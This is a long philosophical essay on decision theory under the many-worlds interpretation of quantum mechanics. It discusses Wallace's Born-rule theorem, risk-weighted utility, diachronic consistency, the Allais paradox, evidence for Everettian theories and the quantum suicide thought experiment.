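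The second objection is harder to answer, because a concern for how branches compare can't be part of the payoff on a single branch. In the commenter's example, which comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, someone might prefer being an astronaut to being a philosopher, but would most like to be an astronaut on one branch and a philosopher on another. On the commenter's reading, Wallace would deny that this is a real desire because no physical process could satisfy it, just as none could satisfy a desire to date someone with an odd number of molecules in her body. The comparison seems weak, because nobody can count the molecules but anyone can let a quantum measurement choose their career.

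### Betraying the old ranking or extending it

An agent that ranked only the three sums of money had no view about spread. When the same result occurs on every branch, there is no gap between branches, so the penalty k doesn't affect the ranking of definite outcomes. Caring about spread would extend the old ranking to cases it didn't cover, but the old ranking doesn't support one value of k over another, including zero.

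An agent that ranked gambles already had a view about B. Its new ranking of gambles matches the old one only if k is zero, and any other value changes some of its choices between acts that are physically the same as before. Whether this is unfaithful to the old ranking depends on whether the new concern comes from something the agent already valued.

In *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, Papineau and Rowe (2023) give an example in which the spread across branches matters in itself. They side with Wallace against Price and keep the Born weights. Ann and Bill have a painful disease, and each week there is one dose of a drug, which would relieve six degrees of pain for Ann or four for Bill. Giving Ann every dose for a year would relieve the most pain, but most people would think it fairer to give Bill some of the doses, perhaps 40%.

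Now suppose the disease lasts only a week and there is one dose. A lottery that gives Ann a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance relieves 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 degrees on average, compared with 6 if Ann is given the drug outright. Papineau and Rowe think the lottery is a mistake if there is only one world. If Bill loses, his 40% chance has done him no good, and if he wins, Ann has suffered more than she needed to. But in many worlds, a quantum lottery relieves successors of both Ann and Bill, as sharing the doses over a year would. Papineau and Rowe think this fairness can matter more than the 0.8 degrees of average relief lost.

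The agent's choice changes, so it breaks agreement on gambles, but its values don't. It always wanted to share real benefits fairly among real people, and it has learned that the lottery does this. A weak point in the argument is that, on the branch where Bill wins, whoever holds the drug could still give it to Ann, who needs it more, and would refuse only out of regard for the Ann on the other branch, who has already had relief. The untreated Ann could object that this does her no good, just as she could object in a single world that a lost chance did her no good.

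The money agent may have no concern for equality to extend to its successors. If it never cared how unequally money was divided among real people, learning that its successors are all real gives it no reason to start caring. An agent that cares about equality has to decide whether its successors are more like several people or like one person at several times.

Penalizing inequality between branches could also count the same concern twice. One commenter on the forum thread understood Buchak to mean that many-worlds changes nothing here, since we can judge an ordinary gamble by its whole pattern of possible results. If the agent already ranked gambles that way, agreement on gambles carries its dislike of spread into the new model, and a further penalty would make it avoid B more strongly than it ever had reason to.

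## Setting the attitude to risk

An agent that accepts the Born rule and weighs its branches accordingly still has to decide how much weight on £100 would make up for leaving the other branches with nothing. Its ranking of the three sums doesn't determine this, and Wallace's theorem doesn't fix the utility of £40.

### Three agents that rank money alike

Three agents all prefer £100 to £40 and £40 to £0. The linear agent, the bolder agent of earlier sections, uses the number of pounds as its utility, so it values A at 40 and B at 0.5 × 100 = 50. The square-root agent uses the square root of the number of pounds, so it values A at about 6.3 and B at 0.5 × 10 = 5.

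The risk-weighted agent also counts every pound equally, but it follows Lara Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility. *What to do when a transformative experience might change your attitudes* (2023) introduces the rule by rewriting ordinary expected utility as the worst case plus the possible gain times its probability. If an option is worth 7 at worst and has a 1/4 chance of being worth 10, its expected utility is 7 + 1/4 × 3 = 7.75. Buchak's rule replaces the probability p with r(p), where the risk function r represents the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p², the option is worth 7 + 1/16 × 3, or about 7.19. With more than two outcomes, the agent starts with the worst and adds the gain from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least as well as the better one.

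If weights replace probabilities and r(p) = p², B is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25. A is still worth 40 because r(1) = 1, so a risk function never affects how an agent ranks definite outcomes.

| Agent | Value of A | Value of B | Choice | Sure sum worth the same as B | Weight on £100 at which it gives up a sure £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 40 | 50 | B | £50 | 0.4 |
| Square-root | 6.3 | 5 | A | £25 | 0.63 |
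| Risk-weighted | 40 | 25 | A | £25 | 0.63 |

The agents in the last two rows agree about more than A and B. The square-root agent gives up £40 when w × √100 is more than √40, and the risk-weighted agent does so when w² × 100 is more than 40, which is the same condition squared. So they make the same choice whenever they compare a sure sum with a bet that pays one prize or nothing.

The two agents choose differently when half the weight gets £100 in any case and the other half gets either A or B. A then gives £100 on weight 0.5 and £40 on weight 0.5, while B gives £100 on weight 0.75 and nothing on the rest. The square-root agent values these at 8.2 and 7.5, so it still prefers A. The risk-weighted agent values them at 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55 and 0.5625 × 100 = 56.25, so it now prefers B.

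### Curved utility and sensitivity to spread

Economists call the square-root agent's caution "risk aversion". Ranking gambles by their average payoff is crude, as Mandolesi remarks, and Bernoulli improved on it by replacing sums of money with their utilities. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who prefers £100 for certain to a 20% chance of £1,000. If £0, £100 and £1,000 have utilities of 0, 1 and 4, the lottery has an expected utility of 0.8 and the sure £100 has a utility of 1. Each extra pound adds less utility than the one before, so the graph of utility against money flattens as the sum grows.

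According to the textbook, this is a strange account of caution, because how much an extra pound matters to someone seems to have nothing to do with risk. A thrill-seeker could value each extra pound much less than the last, and someone who values every penny equally, like the risk-weighted agent, could still avoid risks.

Wallace's theorem allows an agent's utility function for money to have any amount of curvature. For Wallace, one reward is twice as valuable as another if a 50% chance of it is as good as having the other for certain. On this definition, there is no further question of whether the curvature comes from a dislike of risk or from extra money mattering less.

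The theorem excludes the second kind of caution, in which an agent still responds to the spread of results after accounting for what each is worth to it. Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* that a rational agent may care about "global" properties of an act, such as its worst possible outcome. Several rules from earlier sections are extreme versions of this. An agent that judges an act by its worst branch has a risk function equal to 0 for every weight below 1, and an agent that judges by the best branch has a risk function equal to 1 for every weight above 0.

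The agent that subtracts k times the average gap between branches also belongs here. Its rule is the same as Buchak's with

r(p) = (1 − 2k)p + 2kp²

and k = 0.5 gives p² exactly. So the same formula can describe either a dislike of inequality between real successors or an attitude to risk.

We often can't tell from a single choice which kind of caution an agent has. Finkelstein (2009), in *Has the Born rule been proven?*, describes an agent he calls the Egalitarian, who values money in proportion to its amount and wants his descendants to fare as equally as possible. The Egalitarian prefers an act that gives $2 on half the weight and $3 on the other half to one that gives $1 and $4, though both average $2.50. But the square-root agent has the same preference, because it values the two acts at about 1.57 and 1.5. We can tell that the Egalitarian breaks the Born rule only because Finkelstein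 stipulates that the Egalitarian values each dollar equally.

In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies to two critics. Richard Pettigrew argues that expected utility can represent her agents' preferences after all, and Rachael Briggs argues that these agents lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. *Rational risk‐aversion* criticizes both expected utility theory and Buchak's theory for requiring risk to matter in the same way whether the stakes are small or large. The square-root and risk-weighted agents show this pattern, since each would sell an even bet on £100 for £25 and an even bet on £100 million for £25 million. The paper defends another formula, weighted-linear utility theory, but Wallace's theorem rules that out too wherever it departs from expected utility.

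### How diachronic consistency excludes the risk function

Like the agent that penalized gaps between branches, the risk-weighted agent disagrees with its successors when half the branch weight has £100 and the successors in the other half choose between A and B. Those successors value A at 40 and B at 25, so they prefer A. The original agent wants them to take B, because the whole act is then worth 56.25 rather than 55. The risk-weighted agent therefore violates diachronic consistency.

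The square-root agent has no such conflict. The branches with £100 add 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the value of either plan, so they cancel out, and the original agent makes the same comparison as its successors. A risk function prevents this cancellation. When nobody else has £100, raising the weight on £100 from 0 to 0.5 raises r from 0 to 0.25. When half the weight already has it, raising the total from 0.5 to 0.75 raises r by 0.3125, even though the increase in weight is half as large. The £100 branches make B more attractive to the original agent without changing anything on the branches where the choice takes place.

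Finkelstein's Egalitarian has the same problem. He wants his later successors on different branches to fare equally well, as a man might want his grandchildren to, but his immediate successors, like the man's children, care only about their own descendants. Finkelstein does not think it irrational to have a concern that one's descendants will not share. He adds that even an agent who follows the Born rule has such a concern, because it cares about the weights of its branches while its successors do not know the weight of their own branch.

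That comparison isn't quite right, because the square-root agent and its successor never disagree about what to do, though they may think about different things. Suppose the agent cares about a branch of weight 0.1. The successor on that branch can ignore the 0.1, because the weight multiplies the value of every option available there by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

### Keeping to a plan

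The risk-weighted agent could answer that its successors should keep to the plan it made before the branching. It can try to arrange this in three ways.

The agent could lock in B beforehand. It prefers the plan with B by £1.25, so it would pay up to that much on every branch for a machine that removes the choice. Its successors on the choosing half would then hold B, and each would pay up to £15 to get A back. If the agent pays £1 for the lock and they later pay £10 to undo it, the result is £99 on half the weight and £29 on the other half. Without either payment, the result would have been £100 and £40, which is better on every branch.

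An agent gets into this trouble only if it treats each choice as if it were its last. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* calls this myopic and contrasts it with a sophisticated approach, in which an agent works out what it will do later before deciding what to do now. A sophisticated agent won't buy a lock that its successors can undo. It accepts that they will take A and values the whole act at 55. It avoids the needless loss but gives up the pattern it likes best.

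The third way is for the successors to take B without a lock, because that was the plan. This is easier to defend in many worlds than in a single world, where the £100 is only something that might have happened. In many worlds another successor really has the £100, so a successor that cares about other branches still has the original agent's reason for B.

*One world versus many* defends agents who break diachronic consistency, but it describes a case in which they do badly. Someone offers an agent money for each second it stands in a radiation field that carries a small risk of death. Suppose the agent judges acts by the successor at the first percentile, counting from the worst off, and so ignores any result with less than 1% of the weight. If the risk is 0.1% per second, it accepts for one second, and then for each second after that. But it would refuse an offer that bound it for an hour,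 because it would die in branches with about 97% of the weight. Its choice therefore depends on how long each decision is binding. *One world versus many* argues that the rule is well defined once the agent chooses a timescale, and that ordinary decisions are usually far enough apart for the problem not to arise.

Wallace can tolerate rare exceptions, such as someone who asks a friend not to let him order a third glass of wine, but not a conflict that recurs at every branching. Finkelstein objects that nobody makes decisions trillions of times a second. *One world versus many* adds that people's values change constantly and unpredictably, often because of their own earlier choices, so nobody satisfies the axiom exactly. These are good reasons to doubt that the axiom is a strict requirement, but they don't show that an agent should plan for conflicts it can foresee.

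Keeping to a plan also changes the agent's attitude to risk. A successor that applies the risk function to the whole pattern has to include every branch that split off earlier, so its own choice affects only a tiny part of the total weight. Suppose the sums on the other branches are spread evenly between £0 and £100, and r(p) = p². Moving a small amount of weight from £0 to £40 then adds 64% as much value as moving it from £0 to £100. The agent will behave almost like one with a curved utility function that gives £40 a value of 0.64, and it will choose A. If all the other branches have £100 or more, £40 has a value of 0.4 and the agent chooses B. So an agent that keeps to its original plan would be bold or cautious depending on the wealth of copies it can never observe.

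### How Deutsch's units hide the curve

Deutsch's additivity premise rules out a curved utility function from the start. His proof therefore concludes that a game is worth the weighted average of its payoffs, and seems to avoid the question of attitudes to risk. Saunders, like Wallace, accepts the premise only for small bets, and adds in *Derivation of the Born Rule from Operational Assumptions* that it also fails for goods that are useful only in combination.

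The square-root agent can try to satisfy additivity by measuring payoffs in units of utility. B then pays 10 units or 0, and its average of 5 units is worth £25. But the second step of Deutsch's argument adds a fixed payoff whatever the result, and in these units that means adding different sums of money on different branches. Adding 5 units to a successor with nothing means giving it £25, because √25 = 5. A successor with £100 needs another £125 to go from 10 units to 15, because √225 = 15.

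The exchange rate between units and pounds now reflects the agent's caution. Deutsch's derivation assumes that this rate is known. But finding the rate for a risk-averse agent requires knowing which gambles it would accept, and the proof was supposed to establish that.

The premise also helps to establish the weights. *Summing to Uncertainty* (2026) shows that countable additivity follows from Deutsch's postulates, even though his premise looks different. Countable additivity is the rule that the probability of one of several exclusive results occurring is the sum of their probabilities, however long the list. A critic who rejects additivity for money therefore also removes part of the argument about probability. This is one reason Wallace's later proof, which doesn't use the premise, is stronger.

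### Recovering the curve from old choices

An agent that ranked gambles before it accepted many-worlds can recover its utilities from those rankings with von Neumann and Morgenstern's method. The utility of £40 is the probability of winning £100 at which the agent found the gamble exactly as good as a sure £40. For the square-root agent, this is about 0.63.

An agent's records rarely include a case of indifference, and an ordinary choice gives only a bound. Suppose £0 has a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1. If the agent once took a sure £40 over a 0.5 chance of £100, then £40 has a utility of at least 0.5. If it also once turned down a sure £40 for a 0.7 chance of £100, the utility is at most 0.7. A further offer at 0.6 would halve the remaining range. Starting with no information, seven well-chosen offers will fix the utility of £40 to within 0.01. For other sums, such as £20 or £70,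 the agent needs either a new number each time or a smooth curve through the ones it has.

This procedure assumes that the old choices came from expected utility. The risk-weighted agent would also have reported indifference at 0.63, and we would have inferred a curved utility function for an agent that values every pound equally. To check, we can offer the same choice again, but with both options changed to pay £100 with probability one half and otherwise left as they were. The square-root agent still prefers A, and the risk-weighted agent switches to B. If the record contains enough choices of this kind, we can determine the risk function from it as well. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* describes a theorem of hers, modelled on Savage's, that connects an agent's probabilities, risk function and utilities to its preferences among acts.

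The risk-weighted agent can carry its old ranking into many worlds by applying its risk function r to branch weights. The new ranking satisfies agreement on gambles exactly. It violates diachronic consistency, but the old ranking already led to the same conflict between earlier and later choices, so the change of physics didn't cause it.

The number that the procedure gives must also reflect how the agent values the rewards themselves. Finkelstein's Stoic shows how it can fail to do so. The Stoic prefers receiving $1 to receiving nothing. But he reasons that after any act there may be some branch, however tiny its weight, on which all the money in the universe is in his pocket, and he always expects to end up there. He is therefore indifferent among all acts. Finkelstein claims that the Stoic satisfies all of Wallace's axioms, because a utility function that gives every reward the same value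 describes his choices perfectly.

Finkelstein concludes that we need a further assumption to connect the theorem's utility function with what the agent wants. Agreement on definite outcomes is such an assumption, at least if we ignore branches of tiny weight. It requires the agent to rank £100 in every branch above £0 in every branch, which the Stoic doesn't do. But it connects only the order of the utilities to what the agent wants, not the sizes of the gaps between them.

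### When there is only a ranking

An agent that has ranked only the three sums has no record to consult, and every increasing utility curve fits its ranking. It can't settle on one by choosing the simplest unless it already thinks that pounds are the right thing to measure. If we plot utility against pounds, a straight line looks simplest, and it gives £40 a utility of 0.4. But the ranking only orders the outcomes as worst, middle and best, and the simplest spacing for those is 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent would choose B with the first set of utilities and be indifferent between A and B with the second.

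The critic of de Blanc's paper who proposed meta-preferences in 2013 raised the same difficulty with the example of a robot. Its programmers made it risk-averse about a resource X, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of X to an even chance of twice as much. Later it discovers a resource Y that it didn't know existed. The critic argued that only its preferences about utility functions and what it learns about exchanging Y for X could make it risk-averse about Y. He thought there was no predetermined right answer, but that designers who didn't consider the question could be surprised by the robot's behavior.

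Exchange can settle much of the robot's attitude to risk. Suppose its utility is the square root of its holding of X, and it can always trade one unit of Y for four of X. A gamble on Y is then a gamble on X, and the robot should be exactly as cautious about it. If it can't exchange them, it has to choose how to extend its utility function to Y. It could apply a separate square root to Y, and would then value an even chance of two units of Y or nothing at only half a unit for certain. Or it could treat a unit of Y as a unit of X and take the square root of the total. If it already has 100 units of X, the same gamble is then worth almost a full unit, so it will hardly be cautious about Y.

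For an agent that values money, a pound on a branch still buys what a pound always bought, but outcomes are now spread across branches that all exist, instead of across possibilities of which only one happens. An agent that was cautious about chances will be cautious about branch weights only if it can treat a weight of 0.5 as a chance of 0.5, much as it would need an exchange rate to compare two resources.

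### An agent with the Allais preferences

Some agents have old preferences over gambles that no utility function fits. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of Allais's example with an urn of 100 balls.

| Option | Red (80 balls) | Green (19 balls) | Blue (1 ball) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer, red pays nothing | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Riskier, red pays nothing | £0 | £1,200 | £0 |
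| Safer, red pays £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Riskier, red pays £1,000 | £1,000 | £1,200 | £0 |

Many people choose the riskier option when red pays nothing and the safer one when red pays £1,000. Let £0 have a utility of 0, £1,200 a utility of 1 and £1,000 a utility of x. The first choice requires 0.19 > 0.2x, so x must be below 0.95, but the second requires x > 0.8x + 0.19, so x must be above 0.95.

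The risk-weighted agent has these preferences. When red pays nothing, it values the safer option at 0.04 × £1,000 = £40 and the riskier one at 0.0361 × £1,200, or about £43. When red pays £1,000, it values the safer option at £1,000 and the riskier one at about £987.

Suppose a quantum measurement replaces the urn, with weights of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01. The measurement can happen in two stages, and the first shows only whether the result is "red". The successors who don't get "red" can then choose between £1,000 for certain and a further measurement that pays £1,200 on 19/20 of their weight. Their options are the same whatever "red" pays. If their preferences depend only on their own branch, they will choose the same way in both cases, and diachronic consistency then requires the original agent to do the same. So the agent can't keep both of its old preferences and satisfy Wallace's axioms.

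One option is for the agent to decide that one of its preferences was a mistake. Mandolesi reports that many authors dismiss violations of the standard axioms because they think people would correct their choices once shown the error. But according to the textbook, "There is nothing incoherent about a desire for predictability." That defence is harder to use once the agent accepts many-worlds, because it then knows everything the riskier option will produce, as Alice does with B. If the agent instead cared about how badly things could turn out, as Buchak allows, it still has that reason for its preference, because some successor gets nothing.

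The agent could also describe the outcomes more fully. Someone who had a 99% chance of at least £1,000 and got nothing may feel frustrated, so the outcome is "£0 and considerable frustration". Let x be 0.9 and give that outcome a utility of −2. When red pays £1,000, the riskier option is then worth 0.72 + 0.19 − 0.02 = 0.89, just below the 0.9 of the sure £1,000. When red pays nothing, the frustration is slight, and the riskier option is still better, by 0.19 to 0.18. But with x at 0.9, the considerable frustration has to lower utility by more than the difference between £1,200 and a plain £0.

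The textbook points out that the money could go to the agent's children after its death, so nobody would feel frustrated. If the agent still prefers the sure £1,000, we could describe the outcome as "£0 after taking an avoidable risk". Wallace allows descriptions like this. For example, he counted history chosen by a random process as a separate reward.

Each such reward makes it harder to measure utility. The textbook explains that von Neumann's method depends on lotteries between outcomes, and no lottery can have a prize like "£1,000 without taking any risk". In many worlds, the same outcomes conflict with Wallace's axiom of reward availability, because no act can give "£0 after turning down a sure £1,000" to an agent who was never offered one. Wallace concedes that decision theory could not get started if the value of every outcome depended on how it came about.

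If the agent prefers to keep expected utility and simple rewards, it has to choose which old preference to give up. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* calls this kind of difficulty the "Decision Theory Upgrade Problem", which arises when someone switches to a new way of making decisions and has to transfer values that their old method may never have stored as a utility function. The post suggests that an ontological crisis may be an instance of it. A comment on the post proposes that the agent list typical choices, weight them by importance, and add up how bad a new theory's answers look by the standards of the old one. The agent would then adopt the simplest new theory whose total loss is small enough.

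By the risk-weighted agent's old standards, choosing the safer option when red pays nothing loses about £3, and choosing the riskier option when red pays £1,000 loses about £13. If both choices are equally important, the agent should keep the sure £1,000 and set x above 0.95. If it expects to face the first choice more than about four times as often as the second, it should set x below 0.95.

The method can give different answers for different lists of choices. If the list contains only choices between a sure sum and a bet that pays one prize or nothing, the square root fits the risk-weighted agent with no loss. But the square root gives £1,000 a value of about 0.91 on this scale, so an agent using it takes the riskier option in both of Allais's choices and makes its larger mistake. The comment doesn't explain how an agent should decide which choices are typical.

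### Hidden coins and quantum coins

Accepting many-worlds doesn't turn all uncertainty into branching. If someone has already tossed a coin and covered it with a cup, the agent's uncertainty about how it landed is ordinary ignorance. The agent could in principle be cautious about hidden coins and bold about quantum measurements, or the reverse.

*The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* similarly distinguishes an agent's confidence in a theory of the universe from its "quasi-credences" about which measurement result it will see. Its confidence in a theory measures genuine uncertainty, because there is a fact about which theory is true. Its quasi-credences measure only an impression of uncertainty, because every result has a successor who sees it. Price thinks that in many worlds even the rule of maximizing expected utility is a matter of "mere preference". If he is right,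 an agent could adopt one attitude to possibilities and another to branches.

The two attitudes would have to match if Alice were uncertain before the measurement, as *Quantum Probability and Decision Theory, Revisited* argues, but the account on which she is uncertain is the weakest account of branching.

Another argument doesn't need that idea. Suppose an agent is linear about hidden coins, so it values an even bet on £100 at £50, but is a square-root agent about branches, so it values an even quantum bet on £100 at £25. It gets a ticket that pays £100 if a hidden coin matches the result of an electron measurement, heads with "up" or tails with "down". The two results have equal weight. However the coin landed, £100 will be paid in branches with half the total weight, so before the measurement the agent can reason that the ticket is worth £25. After the measurement, every successor knows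 the electron's result but not the coin's, so each holds an ordinary even bet worth £50.

Someone could buy the ticket from the agent for £30 before the measurement and sell it back to every successor for £45 afterwards, leaving each of them £15 poorer. The agent could avoid this by valuing the ticket at £50 from the start. But it would then know that looking under the cup before the measurement would lower its valuation to £25 whatever it saw, so it would lose money to someone who let it look. The agent avoids this conflict if it values the two kinds of bet equally, but faces it for any pair of prizes on which it would pay different prices for an even hidden-coin bet and an even quantum bet.

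This gives agreement on gambles some of the support that Wallace's theorem couldn't provide. The theorem allows the cautious agent, for whom £40 used to have a utility of 0.6, to adopt 0.4 for branches. But the agent still has to decide about hidden coins, and learning about quantum mechanics has given it no reason to change its mind about those. If it keeps 0.6 for coins, adopting 0.4 for branches will put it in conflict with its later self.

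The argument depends on the premise that conflict between an agent and its successors is a fault. An agent that objects to inequality between its successors will say that the ticket guarantees inequality, and that the successors price it higher only because they no longer consider one another. Such an agent has already rejected diachronic consistency, so the argument gives it no reason to change its mind.

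An agent that keeps two attitudes must also account for its uncertainty about physics. Suppose it is linear about chance in a single world and uses the square root for branches. If it believes in many-worlds with probability q and averages the two prices using that probability, it values B at 50 − 25q pounds. It chooses B when q is below 0.4 and A when q is above 0.4, so a philosophical argument about quantum mechanics could change which bets it accepts. An agent with one attitude doesn't need to estimate q to make this choice.

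### Whether quantum randomness makes linear utility trivial

Some people have suggested that many-worlds settles the attitude to risk by itself. The suggestion came up in an online discussion of the hypothesis that total value grows in proportion to the number of good experiences, even for very large populations. An opponent imagined a civilization of 10¹⁰⁰ flourishing people that can take a gamble with a 90% chance of destroying everything and a 10% chance of producing 10¹⁰² people. The average outcome is 10¹⁰¹ people, so the hypothesis favours the gamble, a conclusion he could not accept.

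A commenter replied that the hypothesis looks quite different if the randomness is quantum. The gamble then certainly produces a greater total weight of good experiences, and the hypothesis is only that more is better, which he thought was much harder to deny than a claim about risk. The opponent agreed that it was more plausible, but said that someone might care how people are distributed among the branches. He added that almost every real choice involves ordinary uncertainty, which is different from the Born rule.

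The commenter's step depends on how he defines "total". For a fixed prize, any agent that thinks moving weight to a better outcome improves an act will prefer more weight on the prize. But the gamble also changes the size of the prize. To say that 10¹⁰² people on weight 0.1 is more than 10¹⁰⁰ people on every branch, we have to multiply the number of people by the weight, which already assumes the linear hypothesis that ten times as many people make up for a tenth of the weight.

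The money agent's choice shows this with smaller numbers. B certainly produces 50 weighted pounds and A certainly produces 40, so an agent that maximizes weighted pounds will take B. But B also certainly produces 5 weighted square roots of pounds and A produces 6.3, so an agent that maximizes those will take A. Many-worlds doesn't determine which quantity an agent should maximize.

The commenter's argument is more convincing for people than for money. The square-root agent has a reason to value the second £40 less than the first, because the same successor receives both and has already met its most urgent needs. If experiences matter for their own sake, an extra happy person matters just as much when others on the same branch are happy, so the square-root curve is harder to justify.

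The commenter then asked whether we should want more of our uncertainty to be quantum, or less. The opponent thought this probably depended on what the uncertainty was about. An agent that values money linearly when betting on hidden coins, but by its square root across branches, would want less. It would pay up to £25 to exchange an even quantum bet on £100 for the same bet on a coin under a cup. An agent with the same attitude to both kinds of uncertainty has no reason to prefer either.

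## Testing the result: evidence, survival and unclear branches

Suppose the agent has finished its translation. It weighs branches by the Born rule, and it has worked out from its old gambles that £0, £40 and £100 are worth 0, 0.6 and 1 to it. Ordinary bets can't reveal a fault in this translation, because it reproduces the agent's old choices on them. A fault might show up in stranger cases, when the agent has to explain why it still believes quantum mechanics, decide whether to bet its life on a measurement, or say what it would do if its branches failed to separate.

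### Ten measurements

How evidence bears on many-worlds is still an open question. The theory predicts that someone will see the frequencies that led the agent to accept quantum mechanics, but it makes the same prediction for all other possible frequencies.

In *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves separates the problem of how results can support the theory from the practical problem of how to act. She points out that a single-world theory without chances would have both problems. If we knew only that "up" and "down" were both possible, we would have no grounds for preferring a disaster if the result is "up" to one if it is "down", and no run of results would support the theory. Chances solve both problems in a single world, so the question is whether weights can solve them when the world branches.

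Suppose the agent measures ten electrons from the same source and gets "up" seven times. One theory of the source gives "up" a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.5. In a single world, that exact sequence has a chance of 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.00222, under the first theory and 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.00098, under the second. This result favours the first theory by about 2.3 to 1, so an agent that began with equal confidence in the two should be about 69% confident in the first. With 700 "up" results in 1,000, the odds would be more than 10³⁵ to 1.

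In many worlds, all 1,024 possible sequences occur, and the two theories give the agent's own branch weights of 0.00222 and 0.00098. *Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold, 2008) argues that the agent should update on these weights as it would on chances. The account covers someone who doesn't yet know whether the world branches, so it doesn't assume that many-worlds is correct. Greaves argues that the usual justifications for learning from evidence still apply even if the agent was never uncertain about what would happen.

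We can see how this might work by considering bets planned in advance. Before the measurements, the agent decides how much its successors with this record should pay for a ticket worth £1 if the first theory is true. At a price of x pounds, they gain 1 − x if it is true and lose x if the second theory is. The agent multiplies each amount by its confidence in the theory and by the weight that the theory gives to these successors. The two sides balance when

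0.5 × 0.00222 × (1 − x) = 0.5 × 0.00098 × x

which makes x about 0.69. The successors should therefore bet as though they were 69% confident in the first theory. The agent needs no new principle for this, because a bet on a theory is one more act with different results on different branches.

The agent could go wrong by describing its evidence too loosely. If it takes its evidence to be only that someone sees this record, every branching theory gives that evidence a probability of 1. The agent then can't use the ten results to distinguish 0.7 from 0.5. The results also favour a many-worlds theory over a single-world theory with the same numbers by about 450 to 1, and any other record would favour it too. An agent that reasoned like this could become almost certain of many-worlds by repeating any quantum measurement often enough. Under Greaves and Myrvold's rule, the record favours neither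 theory, since both give it 0.00222.

Branch counting does badly on this test. With one branch per result, every sequence gets a share of 1/1,024 whatever the amplitudes are, so the successors still price the ticket at 50p. The same record also favours a single-world theory with a chance of 0.7 over many-worlds by 2.3 to 1, and a longer record would favour it overwhelmingly. So for an agent that counts branches this way, the evidence that led it to many-worlds becomes evidence against many-worlds.

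### Weights that do nothing

The physicist Adrian Kent thinks Greaves and Myrvold's rule succeeds too easily. In *One world versus many*, he tries it on more of his simulated multiverses. This time, each press of the button replaces a universe with successors, some with a 0 written on a tape and some with a 1. In the simplest version, there is one successor of each kind and the branches have no weights, but the inhabitants believe the branches are weighted and try to discover the weights.

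After ten presses there are 1,024 universes, and 120 of them have seven zeros. Their inhabitants estimate that 0 has a weight of 0.7. By that estimate, universes with six to eight zeros have 70% of the total weight, so the theory looks well confirmed where most of the weight is. But the inhabitants of the 120 universes with three zeros estimate a weight of 0.3, which gives 70% of the total to universes with two to four zeros and only 5% to those with six to eight. Ten presses justify only tentative conclusions, but with more presses nearly everyone becomes confident that the frequency they saw is the true weight, even though there are no weights.

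In a second multiverse, the simulators write a number in the sky of each successor, say 0.75 after a 0 and 0.25 after a 1. Like the written numbers described earlier, these are only decoration and give nobody a reason to trust one record over another.

Kent then adds two multiverses in which the inhabitants do have a reason to care more about the successors with a 0. In the first, the simulators make three identical copies of the successor with a 0 and one copy of the other successor. In the second, they make one of each, but everything feels three times as intense after a 0, and nobody can notice the change.

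| What the simulators do | Reason to care more about successors with a 0 | Share of universes with six to nine zeros after ten presses |
|---|---|---|
| Give the branches no weights | None | 38% |
| Write 0.75 and 0.25 in the sky | None | 38% |
| Make three copies after a 0 and one after a 1 | There are three times as many | 87% |
| Make feelings three times as intense after a 0 | Each feels three times as much | 38% |

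Only the copying multiverse gives most of its inhabitants a record close to the weights. Kent concludes that a weight can have two separate roles. It can be a caring measure, as it is for Greaves, or an "explanatory counting measure", which an agent can use to work out which records to expect. Wallace's theorem supplies at most a caring measure, but testing a theory against evidence requires an explanatory counting measure. An Everettian could postulate that weights have both roles. Kent compares such an Everettian to someone whose theory includes the principle that only people who agree with her count when testing it.

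His examples don't refute the argument from planned bets. If an inhabitant of the fourth multiverse knew the facts and cared three times as much about successors with a 0, he would be right, by his own standards, to plan their bets accordingly. But his concern for them wouldn't explain why his own tape looks as it does. The money agent accepted quantum mechanics partly because it explained laboratory records, so it should want an explanation of those records as well as a betting policy. It would have one if the number of copies of each world were proportional to its weight, as McKenzie proposes. Kent considers a picture of this kind the most sympathetic reading of Greaves and Myrvold, though he finds it hard to take seriously.

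Adlam (2014) goes further in *The problem of confirmation*, concluding that in an Everettian universe experimental evidence could not confirm quantum mechanics at all. Dawid and Thebault (2014) present a dilemma for the Deutsch–Wallace theorem. If agents may already infer weights from frequencies, as they infer chances, the theorem is redundant. If they may not, the theorem conflicts with how people ordinarily reason from frequencies to chances. *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant* replies to both halves and notes that the dilemma had met little opposition.

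Kent also offers single-world physicists a way to do without probability. They can treat a theory as a set of deterministic laws plus a long string of unexplained data, and add the claim that nobody can describe the data much more briefly. If a coin that seemed fair gave 99% heads, a shorter description would exist and the claim would be false. Many-worlds has no equivalent, because every string occurs on some branch, including those with short descriptions. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that this substitute for probability has conceptual problems of its own, and that Kent's worries about many-worlds apply to single-world theories too.

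The agent's position depends on how it justified using weights. If it stipulated that weights play every role chances played, that includes their role in evidence. If it adopted weights only as a measure of how much it cares about its successors, it can defend its bets on theories, but it still has to explain why it should have expected the record it has.

### Betting on survival

Now suppose act S pays £100 on a branch of weight 0.01 and kills the agent instantly and painlessly on the rest. Almost anyone would refuse a 99% chance of death for £100. But an agent that ignores the fatal branches, because no successor experiences them, values S as highly as a guaranteed £100. It prefers S to A, and would still do so if the branch where it survives had a weight of only one billionth.

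Physicists call this thought experiment quantum suicide. Quantum immortality is the claim that one should always expect to survive it. Some Everettians, such as Max Tegmark, accept this claim. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* (2025) examines why Papineau, Carroll and Wallace reject it.

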